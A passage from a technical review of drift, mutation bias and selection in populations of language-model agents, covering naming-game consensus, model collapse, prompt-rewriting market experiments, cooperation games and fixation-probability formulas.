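| Each interaction | One agent speaks, one listener updates | Both choose at once, both update |
| Reward for matching | None | 100 points, or −50 for a mismatch |
| Names | Mostly meaningless strings | Socially loaded words |
| Bias | Fixed | Depends on memory |
| Growing belief | Speakers follow their beliefs exactly | Follows the model's measured responses |
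| Rounds to agreement | Proportional to N | Logarithmic in N, then constant |

Both assume that all agents run on the same model and that any two can meet.

Other experiments gave results between these two. Minegishi and colleagues used a game much like Tanaka's, but with groups of mixed models whose memories began full. For groups of 3 to 24 agents, the number of interactions needed to agree grew as N^1.3 to N^1.4. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models, which decided whether to accept a name that another agent proposed. For groups of 50 to 150 agents, the average exponent was 1.3 for one model and 1.6 for the other two, compared with 1.5 in the classical naming game. With Llama 3.1 8B, the exponent rose from about 1.3 to about 2.0 as the temperature, a setting that makes a model's answers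 more random, was raised. The exponent of about 2.0 matches Tanaka's, but a range of 50 to 150 agents is too narrow to show whether the cause is the same.

The choice of exponent matters little for a dozen agents but a great deal for thousands. Going from 24 agents to 2,400 would multiply the number of interactions per agent by 100 under Tanaka's rule, by about 5 with an exponent of 1.35, and by about 2.5 under a logarithmic rule.

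Pure drift seems too slow to describe real models. With a = 0.2 and three names, 24 agents would need about 27,000 interactions to come close to agreement under Tanaka's formula, but groups of that size had only 720 in the experiments. The real agents must have had a much higher a, or some other push towards agreement. Minegishi and colleagues found such a push in their models, which repeated the most common name in their memory at a higher rate than its share of that memory.

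### Networks, holdouts and mixed groups

Real agents seldom meet at random. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the simulated agents from the earlier study on networks of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network. The word that wins most often when agents meet at random is therefore usually a good predictor of the winner on a network.

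Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. When any agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of groups of 1,000 and in every larger group. When each agent had only four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of the time with 1,000 agents and every time with 100,000. Larger populations made the outcome more certain in both cases, but the network determined which word won. Sparse networks could also slow agreement by up to a factor of twelve. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) had live agents play on networks of 16. De Nobili and colleagues report its finding that longer memories slowed agreement on decentralised networks but made groups on centralised networks settle sooner into separate camps.

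Agents that never switch can also overturn an established name. Ashery and colleagues let a group of agents agree on one name, then added holdouts that always used the other. The share of holdouts needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which name the group had started with. Replacing the strong name generally took more holdouts. With Llama 3.1, groups that started on the weak name abandoned it without any holdouts.

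The share of holdouts needed also depends on their position in the network, which a count of each name's users doesn't show. On a network where a few hubs had many connections, Passaro and colleagues found that the typical share needed was 3% if the holdouts occupied the hubs, 16% if they were placed at random and 35% if they had the fewest connections.

In groups that mix several models, some agents behave like partial holdouts. Minegishi and colleagues grouped eight large, eight medium and eight small models from the same family, and filled each agent's memory with a meaningless name assigned to its model. In all seven families, the most capable model's name won most often. When a group mixed only two sizes, the larger model's name won 67% to 83% of the time, depending on the family. When three models of similar size from different families competed, their names won 39%, 36% and 25% of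 runs, and none had a clear advantage.

They explain the result by giving each name a strength, w, which depends on the model that started with it. A name's share grows when w times that share exceeds the average of that quantity across the group. For Google's Gemma 4 family, the fitted strengths were 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If the group used only those two names, the larger model's name would tend to grow from any share above about 42%, while the smaller model's name would need more than 58%. The names were meaningless strings, so this advantage came entirely from the agents that first used them. The larger models kept repeating the name that dominated their memory, even as other names began to enter it.

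## What changes when language models do the copying

A language model usually changes a system prompt, a program or an essay when it copies it, whereas agents in the naming game pass on names unaltered. Over many rounds, small changes can add up to a trend that an observer could mistake for selection, even if nobody favours any variant. Rare forms can vanish through drift when a model learns from a finite sample that happens to leave them out. A model can also introduce mutation bias by consistently changing text in one direction, for example towards plainer phrasing.

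### How rare words disappear

*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) analyses a collection of text in which imitations gradually replace the original. Each round fits a simple language model to the current text, then replaces some or all of that text with the model's output. Riis uses *n-gram* models, which predict each word from the few words before it by counting what followed those words in the text. The simplest version ignores context and draws each word with a probability equal to its share of the text.

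Suppose a word has a share p. One draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and the draws are independent, so the chance that M draws all miss it is

(1 − p)^M.

A word that occurs once in 100,000 words has a 37% chance of being absent from the next 100,000. For a word that occurs five times, the chance is 0.7%. If the new text replaces all of the old, an absent word never returns, because the model assigns no probability to words it hasn't seen.

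With full replacement, this is the Wright-Fisher model without fitness differences. The individuals are the M positions in the text, the variants are words, and each new word is a copy of one drawn at random from the old text. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (2024) had already suggested that language models retrained on their own output lose diversity through this kind of fixation.

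A word that starts with one occurrence has a 14% chance of surviving twelve rounds, compared with 77% for a word that starts with ten. Every word's expected count still stays the same, because the one rare word in seven that survives has about seven occurrences on average. Someone comparing the vocabulary before and after might mistakenly conclude that the model avoids rare words.

Riis ran the process on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using a model that predicts each word from the two before it. After twelve rounds of full replacement, 41% to 47% of each author's vocabulary remained, but only about 17% to 21% of the distinct three-word sequences. When the model has lost a sequence, it falls back on a shorter context that many other phrases share, so its prose becomes more generic.

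### Replacing only part of the text

Riis also lets a fraction α of the text change each round, but the main text and the appendix make different sampling assumptions. In the main text, the old material keeps each word's share, x, exactly. The model draws M new words, K of which are the word in question, and the new share is a weighted average:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αK/M.

Only the second term is random, and its variance is α²x(1 − x)/M. A Wright-Fisher population of size Ne has a variance of x(1 − x)/Ne, so here Ne = M/α².

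In the appendix, the text always contains M words. A random selection of (1 − α)M words stays, and the model supplies only αM new ones. This adds variance in two ways. The smaller batch averages out less luck, and chance also affects which old words stay. Each adds α(1 − α)x(1 − x)/M, which gives

Ne = M/(α(2 − α)).

Riis gives half this value because the appendix follows the convention for organisms with two copies of every gene. If a quarter of 100,000 words are replaced each round, Ne is 1.6 million under the main text's assumption and about 229,000 under the appendix's.

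Each formula is correct for a different kind of collection. The main text's formula suits a training set that mixes old and new data in fixed proportions, so no word ever disappears from it completely. With α = 0.25, a word that the model stopped producing would still have 5.6% of its original share after ten rounds. The appendix describes a store of fixed size that deletes material at random. Its formula matches the one Alexandre and colleagues found for partly replaced populations, after converting rounds into generations. Replacing less text per round slows drift in such a store but doesn't change a word's chance of eventually taking over.

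Neither formula fits Riis's experiments with partial replacement well. Replacing half the text each round left 81% to 84% of the vocabulary after twelve rounds. The main text's rule predicts no loss. Under the appendix's rule, a word that occurs once has a 17% chance of surviving, barely above the 14% under full replacement, so the vocabulary should have shrunk almost as much. Perhaps the simulation kept many of the same passages every round, which would have protected the words in them.

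Fresh outside data can also prevent losses. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), a small neural network trained repeatedly on its own output went from thirty kinds of output to one within fifteen generations. It kept all thirty when about 10% of its training data was real. A simpler mathematical model needed only 5%. The paper attributes the difference to the network's "sharpening bias", a form of mutation bias.

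### What filtering preserves

People and software seldom publish everything a model writes, and choosing what to publish is a form of selection. Riis compares *descriptive* publication, in which agents publish whatever is typical of the existing text, with *normative* publication, in which they favour text that meets some standard, such as code that passes its tests or a valid proof.

An experiment with a five-symbol alphabet measured how much of the structure in five-symbol blocks a model of three-symbol sequences could not reproduce. This amount fell almost to zero within 40 rounds under the descriptive rule, but settled at 2.57 bits, out of a possible 4.64, under the normative rule. The normative result is less surprising given that those agents drew 80% of each round's text from a fixed set of target blocks, which kept restoring the structure. The calculation also assumed an infinite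 amount of text, so it does not show how strict a filter has to be to overcome drift in a finite collection.

A filter can also reduce variety. Riis favoured words that let the Conan Doyle model continue for five more steps without falling back on a shorter context. The model then went longer before falling back, but its text became more repetitive.

Riis presents n-gram models as a case that can be solved exactly, and does not claim that modern language models behave the same way. Any finite batch of text can still leave out a rare word. If the word has probability p on each of M independent draws, the chance that it never appears is (1 − p)^M. But a modern model assigns some probability to almost every word and may know the missing one from earlier training, so the loss need not be permanent.

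In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested filtering on two fairly small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten rounds, the current model wrote 50,000 passages, and the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on all of them, a random 70%, or the 70% that another model scored highest for clear and consistent content. One measure was how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar grammatical forms. For LLaMA-2, it started at 0.41 and ended at 0.31 with no filter, 0.33 with the random filter and 0.48 with the quality filter. The random filter discarded just as much text, so the quality filter's benefit came from which passages it kept.

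### Programs that return to the same structures

In the selection-free experiment by Gurkan and colleagues, a language model repeatedly altered a program, each time starting from its previous result, for 300 mutations. The researchers accepted every valid program, however well it worked. The programs controlled an agent on a grid and were written in a small language with commands such as "turn left" and tests such as "is there a wall ahead?". In the main experiment, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite made the changes, and each of 50 wordings of the request was paired with each of three starting programs, giving 150 chains.

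The researchers counted distinct programs and distinct structures. When counting structures, they ignored details such as whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of chains, over 93% of mutations returned to a structure the chain had already visited. The median chain visited only about ten structures. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

For comparison, the researchers ran 150 chains with a classical mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with a randomly generated one. These chains visited about 143 structures each, so roughly half of their mutations also returned to a known structure. The small programming language therefore can't explain why the language model found so few structures.

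The size of the changes may explain part of the difference. The classical method often replaces a large piece of a program, while many of the 50 requests were for "small", "slight" or "minor" changes. One request, for "exploratory modifications", averaged 140 structures over 30 repeated chains, about as many as the classical method. But a request for "structural changes" produced only 47 to 55, so the range stayed narrower even when the request was for new structures.

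The amount of variation was hard to predict from a request's wording. Starting from the small program, five requests for small changes each produced four distinct programs, while a request for "minor but meaningful modifications" produced 41. Variation also depended on the model. In a smaller comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as six programs and a single structure in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning on produced up to 301 programs and 225 structures. This comparison had only one chain per model and wording, so the ranking of models is tentative.

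To test whether separate chains converge on the same structure, researchers need to start them from different structures. A chain's return to old structures is not enough evidence on its own. With one of the requests for a small mutation, 30 chains from the same starting program visited an average of just 1.7 structures each, and most never left the structure they started with. Those chains would have ended at the same structure even if the model had no favourite and only made cautious changes.

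### Texts with different starting points

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, started from 20 human-written texts and ran five chains of 50 rewrites from each. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, and three instructions: to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. After every rewrite they measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

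They then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final value from its initial one. Suppose the final length is 400 characters plus half the initial length. A text of 1,000 characters would end at 900, one of 600 would end at 700, and one of 800 would stay at 800. Repeating the process brings every text towards 800, which is the *attractor*. For a line with intercept I and slope c, the attractor is I/(1 − c) and its strength is 1 − c. A strength of 1 means that the starting text no longer affects the result.

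Toxicity quickly fell to nearly zero whatever the initial text. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it, presumably because rephrasing keeps the result closer to the original. What the texts converged on also depended on the model, with GPT-3.5 making them shorter on average and GPT-4o mini making them longer.

Fitting a straight line can identify only one attractor, even if there are several. With the Llama 3 models, positivity ended up clustered around two values, so a fitted attractor between them would describe few of the texts.

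### How mutation bias differs from selection

Suppose that each copy of variant A turns into B with probability u, and each copy of B turns into A with probability v. If A and B have equal fitness, A's expected share in the next generation is

x′ = (1 − u)x + v(1 − x).

The share stops changing at v/(u + v), and each generation multiplies its distance from that point by 1 − u − v. With u = 3% and v = 1%, A's share tends towards 25%. If it starts at 90%, its expected value after 100 generations is about 26%. If it starts at 10%, the expected value is about 25%.

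Unlike biased copying, selection can only change the shares of variants that already exist. If every agent carries A, biased copying can produce a B agent, but no fitness advantage can. *Technohybridism* (2026) makes the converse point that models cannot spread a wording they never propose, whatever standards people use to choose among the proposals.

When selection favors a useful instruction but mutation bias works against it, a large population may not preserve it. Suppose the instruction gives an agent an advantage of s, but the rewriting model drops it from 3% of copies and never restores it. Agents with the instruction then multiply at (1 + s) × 0.97 times the rate of the others. Unless s exceeds about 3.1%, the instruction eventually disappears, even from a population of a million agents. With an advantage of 5%, it would settle at about 37% of a large population. A firm could avoid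 this loss by copying that line of the prompt exactly and letting the model rewrite only the rest.

A record of parents and offspring can separate biased copying from differences in which agents are copied. Suppose the agents' prompts average 100 words, the parents of the next generation average 102 when weighted by their number of offspring, and the offspring average 110. Then two words of the increase came from which agents the firm copied, and eight came from rewriting. George Price's 1970 equation for evolutionary change divides the change in any measurable trait this way. It doesn't separate selection from luck within the two-word increase, since both affect which agents leave offspring.

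### Repeating the experiment

As in the naming game, repeated runs can help to separate the causes. Drift tends to send them in different directions, while mutation bias sends them the same way even without selection. Selection can also make runs agree, so the experimenter needs a second set of runs with random copying, like Pilgrim and colleagues' neutral control. In a large enough population, the main cause should produce these patterns for variants that are common at the start:

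| Main cause of change | Runs with random copying | Runs with ordinary copying |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Go different ways | Go different ways |
| Mutation bias | Go the same way | Go the same way |
| Selection | Go different ways | Go the same way |

In a small population, drift can hide the bias. A formula that follows from Sewall Wright's work gives the long-run variance of A's share between runs as m(1 − m)/(1 + 2N(u + v)), where m is the average share, v/(u + v). With the copying probabilities above, the standard deviation is about 27 percentage points for 20 agents and 5 points for 1,000. Two runs with 20 agents could easily end with very different shares of A under the same bias.

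The runs must also include some randomness. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase sentences 50 times. When the models always chose the most likely next word, they soon fell into short cycles. Given "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "begin" and "start", and Llama 3.1 8B between "The story commences" and "The narrative begins". Repeating such a run with the same settings would normally give the same result, so agreement between the runs would not be evidence for or against drift. When the models sampled their words at random, they kept producing new sentences for longer.

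Guo and colleagues come closest to carrying out the test on real models. They ran the unfiltered process five times with different random choices, and a measure of the difference between the runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. The share of regular verb forms, such as "wringed" instead of "wrung", rose from 62% to 85–89% in all five runs. Drift would have made some verbs more regular and others less so, and the runs would have diverged.

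Different starting points led to similar results too. Guo and colleagues used both ordinary text and artificial text with completely regular grammar. The two kinds began with scores of 0.41 and 0.52 on a measure of how closely form matched meaning, and ended at 0.31 and 0.33. This is good evidence of a shared bias in copying, although the researchers' settings caused part of it. Their sampling method excluded the least likely words at each step, and lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the final share of regular verb forms from 81% to 92%. They also retrained the same original model every time, so each generation started with the same tendencies. The same would be true of a firm that always uses one model to rewrite its agents' prompts.

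## Markets that remove and copy agents

Pilgrim and colleagues built a small version of such a firm, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote every prompt. One of the three conditions was the neutral control described earlier. In the other two, rewritten copies of profitable agents replaced agents that ran out of money.

### Two ways to go bankrupt

Each run began with twenty agents whose prompts were rewrites of the same short instruction to answer arithmetic problems and submit the result with a tool. In each of 25 rounds, all twenty agents got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The researchers had switched off Claude's extended thinking, so an agent could work through the steps only by writing them out in its reply. Writing out the steps used tokens, the word fragments that a language model generates.

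Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the token market, wrong answers had no penalty, but every token of output cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. Its replacement received a rewritten copy of the prompt of a parent chosen at random from the five surviving agents with the highest profit per round played.

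The agents had no information about any of this, no memory of earlier rounds and no feedback. The rewriting instruction contained nothing about the payment rule either. Any adaptation to the market therefore had to come from which agents the market removed and which it copied.

These prices imply very strong selection. An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, but at the start the agents were right only 37% of the time. Three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a newcomer. In the token market, the break-even point was 100 tokens per answer. The average agent started at 309 tokens per answer, a rate that would bankrupt it in the fifth round.

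The results, averaged over ten runs of each condition, were:

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, round 1 | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Correct answers, round 25 | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer, round 1 | 312 | 309 | 310 |
| Tokens per answer, round 25 | 443 | 160 | 383 |

The surviving prompts fit these figures. Late prompts in the accuracy market contained phrases such as "Double-check your calculations", while one in the token market read "You are a silent calculator".

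Agents in the same run are related, so Pilgrim and colleagues treated each run as a single observation. Pairing each of a market's ten runs with each of the ten control runs gives 100 pairs. The accuracy market had higher final accuracy than the control in 84 pairs, and the token market in only 4. Every token-market run finished with lower token use than every control run. All three differences remained significant after a correction for the paper's twelve tests. The accuracy market's token use was higher than the control's, but not significantly, so the rise may not be due to selection.

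### Why accuracy collapsed

Accuracy fell from 37% to 10% in the token market, although the market neither rewarded correct answers nor penalized wrong ones. It fell because the model needs to write out its working to get such problems right. Across all 1,751 agents, average token use and average accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and the correlation was about as strong within each condition, including the control. Pilgrim and colleagues call these *correlated traits*, following the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold, because selection on one also changes the other.

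In a simplified example, 40% of agents have a prompt that makes them work step by step, using 450 tokens and getting 95% of answers right. The other 60% answer at once, using 100 tokens and getting 5% right. The population averages 240 tokens and 41% accuracy. In the token market, a step-by-step agent loses 350 units a round and goes bankrupt in the third, while an agent that answers at once breaks even. If bankruptcies reduce the step-by-step agents to 5% of the population, average token use drops to about 118 and accuracy to about 10%.

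The payment rule alone was enough to predict the fall in token use, but predicting the fall in accuracy also required knowing how token use and accuracy are correlated in this model. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the task because they expected that correlation, and they point out that others may be much harder to foresee.

The paper suggests charging agents for both token use and mistakes, which might prevent the collapse. The final averages give a rough idea of the fine needed. The accuracy market's agents used 283 more tokens per answer than the token market's agents but made 84 fewer mistakes per 100 answers. At 1 unit per token, they would therefore lose less money than the token market's agents only if the fine for a mistake exceeded about 337 units.

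### The control's rise from 38% to 67%

In the control, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points even though survival and parentage were random. The test statistic implies that it rose in at least seven of the ten runs. The p-value is 0.039 before correction for twelve tests and 0.117 after. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore report no significant change but say they can't rule out some mutation bias.

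With ten runs, failing a corrected test is weak evidence that nothing changed. Token use also rose in the control, and mutation bias is a plausible explanation, because a language model free to vary a short instruction may well add demands for care and explanation.

The control's rise changes how much of each market's result can be attributed to selection. The accuracy market gained 57 points from its starting point but finished only 27 points above the control. In the token market, accuracy fell 27 points from its starting point but finished 57 points below the control. If the control's rise reflects a real bias, a simple before-and-after comparison exaggerates the effect of selection in the accuracy market and understates it in the token market.

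The comparison with the control also compares agents on the same problems in the final rounds, because each of the ten sets of problems appeared in all three conditions. A before-and-after comparison uses different problems, so an easy last problem would make a whole population look as if it had improved.

However, subtracting the control's result probably overcorrects for bias in the accuracy market, because the control copied agents more often. The control removed two agents per round, a rate meant to match or exceed the rates in both markets. The token market averaged 1.99 removals per round, but the accuracy market averaged only 0.74. By the last round, the average control agent was about 2.4 rewrites away from a founder. The average agent in the accuracy market would be about 0.9 rewrites away if any agent could have been a parent. If each rewrite added the same amount to accuracy, bias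 would account for about 11 of the accuracy market's 57 points and selection for most of the rest.

### How many founders should have descendants

Pilgrim and colleagues also recorded which of the twenty founders still had descendants at the end. An average of 5.1 founding lineages survived in the accuracy market, 1.3 in the token market and 6.7 in the control. Interpreting these numbers requires knowing how many lineages would survive by luck after the same number of replacements. Pilgrim and colleagues don't give that figure, but it can be estimated.

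Start with the final twenty agents and trace their ancestry backwards, one replacement at a time. Suppose that at some point they all descend from k agents. Going back past one more replacement reduces k by one if both the newly copied agent and its parent are among the k. Under neutral copying, the probability of this is

k(k − 1)/(20 × 19).

The loss of a lineage is certain when k is 20 but has a probability of 8% when k is 6, so the first lineages disappear quickly and the last few slowly. The number of replacements can be calculated from the number of agents that took part. Over ten runs each, there were 386 agents in the accuracy market, 685 in the token market and 680 in the control.

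| | Replacements per run before the last round | Lineages expected under neutral copying | Lineages observed | Share of the largest lineage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral control | 48 | about 6 | 6.7 | 32% |
| Accuracy market | 19 | about 10 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 49 | about 6 | 1.3 | 93% |

The control is slightly above the calculated value. Single runs should vary with a standard deviation of about 1.2 lineages, so chance could explain a gap this size over ten runs.

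Comparing the accuracy market's 5.1 lineages with the control's 6.7 leaves out most of the difference, because the accuracy market made fewer than half as many replacements and should have kept more lineages. Neutral copying would have needed about 60 replacements to reach 5.1 lineages and about 420 to reach the token market's 1.3. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all twenty final agents descended from one founder, an outcome that neutral copying would produce in fewer than one run in a thousand.

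### Luck among the top five

The calculation assumes that any agent can become a parent, but in the markets only five agents could at any one time. This lowers the effective population size, Ne, so lineages disappear faster even when all prompts are equally good. The lineages that took over therefore did not necessarily have better prompts.

If a firm replaced all twenty agents at once and drew every parent from the same five randomly picked agents, only 4.9 founding lineages would remain on average. The accuracy market kept 5.1 lineages after about the same number of replacements, so its lineage count alone doesn't show that some founders had better prompts than others.

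The longer luck kept an agent among the top five, the more the top-five rule strengthened drift in the real markets. If chance picked five new candidates for every replacement, the rule would make no difference, since a random choice from a random five is the same as a random choice from everyone. But the markets ranked each agent by its average profit over all its rounds, so early luck could last for several rounds. In the accuracy market, a newcomer that had answered one problem correctly also ranked equal to an agent that had answered twenty correctly.

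The token market is harder to explain by drift. After three complete replacements with five random parents each time, an average of 2.6 lineages would remain, and one founder would take over in about 4% of runs. The token market had fewer than two and a half generations of turnover, yet one founder took over in 80% of runs. Even so, drift can explain any lineage count if the effective population size (Ne) is low enough, and nobody measured Ne in the markets.

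Better evidence for selection is that token use fell in all ten token-market runs, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times if rises and falls were equally likely. The rewriting model's habits can't easily explain the fall either, since token use rose in the control. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose in all ten runs, but it also rose in most control runs, so the case for selection there depends on the size of the rise.

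A selected population can also contain its own control, in inherited text that doesn't affect survival. Hintze (2026) studied tiny language models in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Each model reproduces by writing out a "genome", a program that trains the next model to write the same program. Mistakes in the copy are the mutations. One genome included 1,027 bytes of comments, which the models copy but never run. A mistake that turned "ever" into "evs." in a comment passed to all twenty of the mutant's offspring. Changes to the comments can't affect survival, but they go through the same bottlenecks as changes to the working code. In Hintze's experiments, the selected parts of a genome adapted and the rest drifted.

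The same comparison would be possible with the market prompts. A trait with no effect on an agent's balance, such as the level of formality, should change in different directions in different runs, even where a single founder took over. If it changed in the same direction in every run, the cause would probably be the rewriting model or a link between formality and token use.

Anyone who knew that tokens cost money could have predicted that terse prompts would take over in the market experiment. Predicting which of the twenty founders those prompts would descend from would at least require measuring each founder's token use at the start. Even then, the prediction might fail, because a rewrite could make a wordy founder's descendants terse.

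### Cooperation between generations

The neutral control resolved a problem that an earlier experiment had left open. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of twelve agents play a "Donor Game". In each round the agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give some of its resources to the other, which received twice the amount given. A group becomes rich if everyone gives generously, but each agent does better, at least in the short run, by keeping what it has. Donors saw how the recipient had treated its last partner, so they could reward generosity.

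Vallinder and Hughes ran groups of agents for ten generations, five times each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now old models. The six richest agents survived each generation of twelve rounds, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies. On average, the Claude groups grew richer over the generations. The GPT-4o groups became slightly poorer in all five runs, and several Gemini groups improved and then collapsed.

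Selection is only one possible cause of these trends. The agents knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so new agents could have worked out a better strategy regardless of which agents had survived. The models may also have been biased in how they modified the advice, a possibility Vallinder and Hughes raise. In their best Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in the best GPT-4o run they were often less generous. Under Price's method, that part of the change came from copying, and the rest came from the survivors' advantage in generosity over the agents that dropped out. That advantage was increasingly positive in six generations of the Claude run and in two of the GPT-4o run.

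The paper proposes testing for a bias by comparing new agents' strategies while the rest of the population stays fixed. A neutral control with six randomly chosen survivors would also have helped.

The five Claude runs also differed widely. The three that became cooperative started with average donations of 50%, 53% and 54%, while the two that failed started at 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group needs a minimum level of initial generosity. The outcome would then depend on luck in the first few strategies, much as a small naming-game group follows whichever word gets ahead early. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, since the two failed runs would have the two lowest starting values one time in ten even if starting donations had no effect.

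The experiment did remove one source of drift. Agents that received a donation in the final round had an advantage over that round's donors, whatever their strategies. Each generation therefore played the game twice, with these roles reversed the second time, and survival depended on each agent's average result.

Founding lineages would mean little in this experiment. Each new agent read the advice of all six survivors, so in effect it had six parents. A useful idea from one agent could spread without the rest of that agent's strategy, which reduces hitchhiking.

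### Group size and population size

Pilgrim and colleagues always used twenty agents and Vallinder and Hughes always used twelve, so neither experiment shows where selection gives way to drift. In the token market, selection was probably too strong for a moderate change in population size to matter much. In a population of twenty, drift takes over when an agent's disadvantage falls to roughly 5%, and an agent that goes bankrupt in round three is at a far greater disadvantage than that. Finding the boundary would require testing several population sizes with much smaller price differences. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems (2026)*, which applies the Moran process to strategies written by newer models, gives population scale as one of two possible explanations for conflicting results but does not settle the question.

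The simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* played in groups of either 4 or 64, but always copied from a population of 512. Group size therefore changed the incentives while population size stayed the same. One game doubles each contribution to a common fund and splits it equally among the group. A user who contributes one unit gets back 2/n of a unit in a group of n, so keeping the unit yields 0.5 more than contributing it in a group of four and 0.97 more in a group of 64. In the larger groups, imitation led to populations dominated by selfish instructions, with poor results for everyone.

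Population size would matter there when payoffs differ only slightly. The study scales payoffs from 0 to 1. If one choice always earned 0.02 more than another, it would win from an even start more than 99% of the time among 512 users, but only about 55% of the time among 20.

Population size can also change which variant selection favours. *Cooperation Without Adaptation (2026)* studied a game in which a table of players must jointly contribute enough to avert a loss. When the whole population was a single table, selection favoured Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which contributed least and so did better than its tablemates. At a risk level of 90%, tables of models selected this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for tables of models chosen at random. In larger populations, a model also competes with players at other tables, so doing better than its tablemates is not enough.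 At moderate and high risk, selection in these larger populations favoured Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which achieves the best possible collective result when it plays against copies of itself.

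## Selection calculated from games between models

Agents actually replaced one another in the market experiments, but researchers can also calculate which model would take over if users copied the more successful ones. To do this, they have models play a game in different combinations and record what each one earns. Only the games require much computation, so researchers can use one set of payoffs to calculate results for any population size and any number of generations.

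Game theorists call a table of payoffs measured from games between models an *empirical game*. Each model is one variant, and its average payoff is its fitness. Calculating selection from these payoffs also requires assuming a rule for which agents copy which others.

### From payoffs to a takeover

Most of these calculations use the *Fermi rule*, which the simulated users in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* also followed. An agent compares itself with a randomly chosen other and copies it with probability

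1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the other agent's payoff minus its own. The number β sets the strength of selection. If β is 0, agents copy half the time whatever the payoffs, and only drift remains.

Under this rule, variant A is e^(βΔ) times as likely to gain a place as to lose one, where Δ is now A's payoff lead over B. This lead therefore acts like a relative fitness of r = e^(βΔ) in the Moran model. If the lead never changed, the constant-fitness formulas would apply directly.

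In a game, though, an agent's payoff depends on whom it plays, so A's lead changes as A spreads. This is called frequency-dependent selection. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) compares constant selection to movement across a fixed landscape. Under frequency-dependent selection, the landscape changes as the population moves.

Let Δ(i) be A's lead when i of the N agents carry A. In the constant case, each additional A agent added 1/r times as much to A's chances as the one before it. Now that factor is e^(−βΔ(i)), which differs from step to step. The contributions must still add up to 1, so a single A newcomer takes over with probability

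ρ = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ(1)) + e^(−β[Δ(1)+Δ(2)]) + … + e^(−β[Δ(1)+…+Δ(N−1)])).

The lead at the first step, Δ(1), appears in every term after the 1, but the lead at the last step appears only in the final term. A disadvantage while A is rare therefore hurts A more than an equal disadvantage later.

### The one-third law

Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give a small game that shows what this can lead to. Suppose agents work in pairs, and prompt A tells them to share their notes while prompt B tells them not to. Their payoffs are:

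| | Partner has A | Partner has B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with A earns | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Agent with B earns | 2.2 | 2.0 |

In a large population where a share x of agents carry A, A agents earn 1.8 + 1.1x on average and B agents earn 2.0 + 0.2x. B agents earn more when x is below 2/9, or about 22%, and A agents earn more when it is above. A few A agents among B agents would always die out in an infinite population, but in a finite one drift can raise A's share above 22%, after which selection favors A.

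*Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) shows that, in a large population of size N under weak selection, a lone A is more likely to take over than a neutral newcomer, whose chance is 1/N, if the crossing point is below one third.

The one-third fraction follows from the formula for ρ. When selection is weak, each exponential is close to 1 minus β times the sum of the leads in it, so ρ exceeds 1/N if a weighted sum of A's leads is positive. The lead at count i appears in N − i terms, so the weights fall linearly as i rises. With those weights, A's average share is one third. A's lead also changes linearly, so the sign of the sum depends only on who is ahead when A has a third of the population. In this example, A earns 2.17 at that share and B earns 2.07, so selection favours A.

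Nowak and colleagues used the law to explain how cooperation can start among agents that always cheat. They considered a newcomer that cooperates in the first round and then repeats its partner's last move. With their example payoffs, selection favours the newcomer in a large population if pairs play more than 3 rounds on average. This threshold rises to 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

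The law can mislead when payoffs strongly affect copying. Taylor and colleagues let the payoffs in the note-sharing game count fully as fitness, and A then beat the neutral odds only in populations of 10 to 76. With 30 agents, their formula gives a lone A a 3.9% chance of taking over, compared with 3.3% for a neutral newcomer. From 77 agents upwards, A has to gain too many agents against selection before it reaches 22% of the population. *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations* points out that the law holds only if selection becomes weak first and the population becomes large afterwards. A firm with thousands of agents and noticeable payoff differences should therefore use the full formula.

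### Ranking agents that beat each other in a circle

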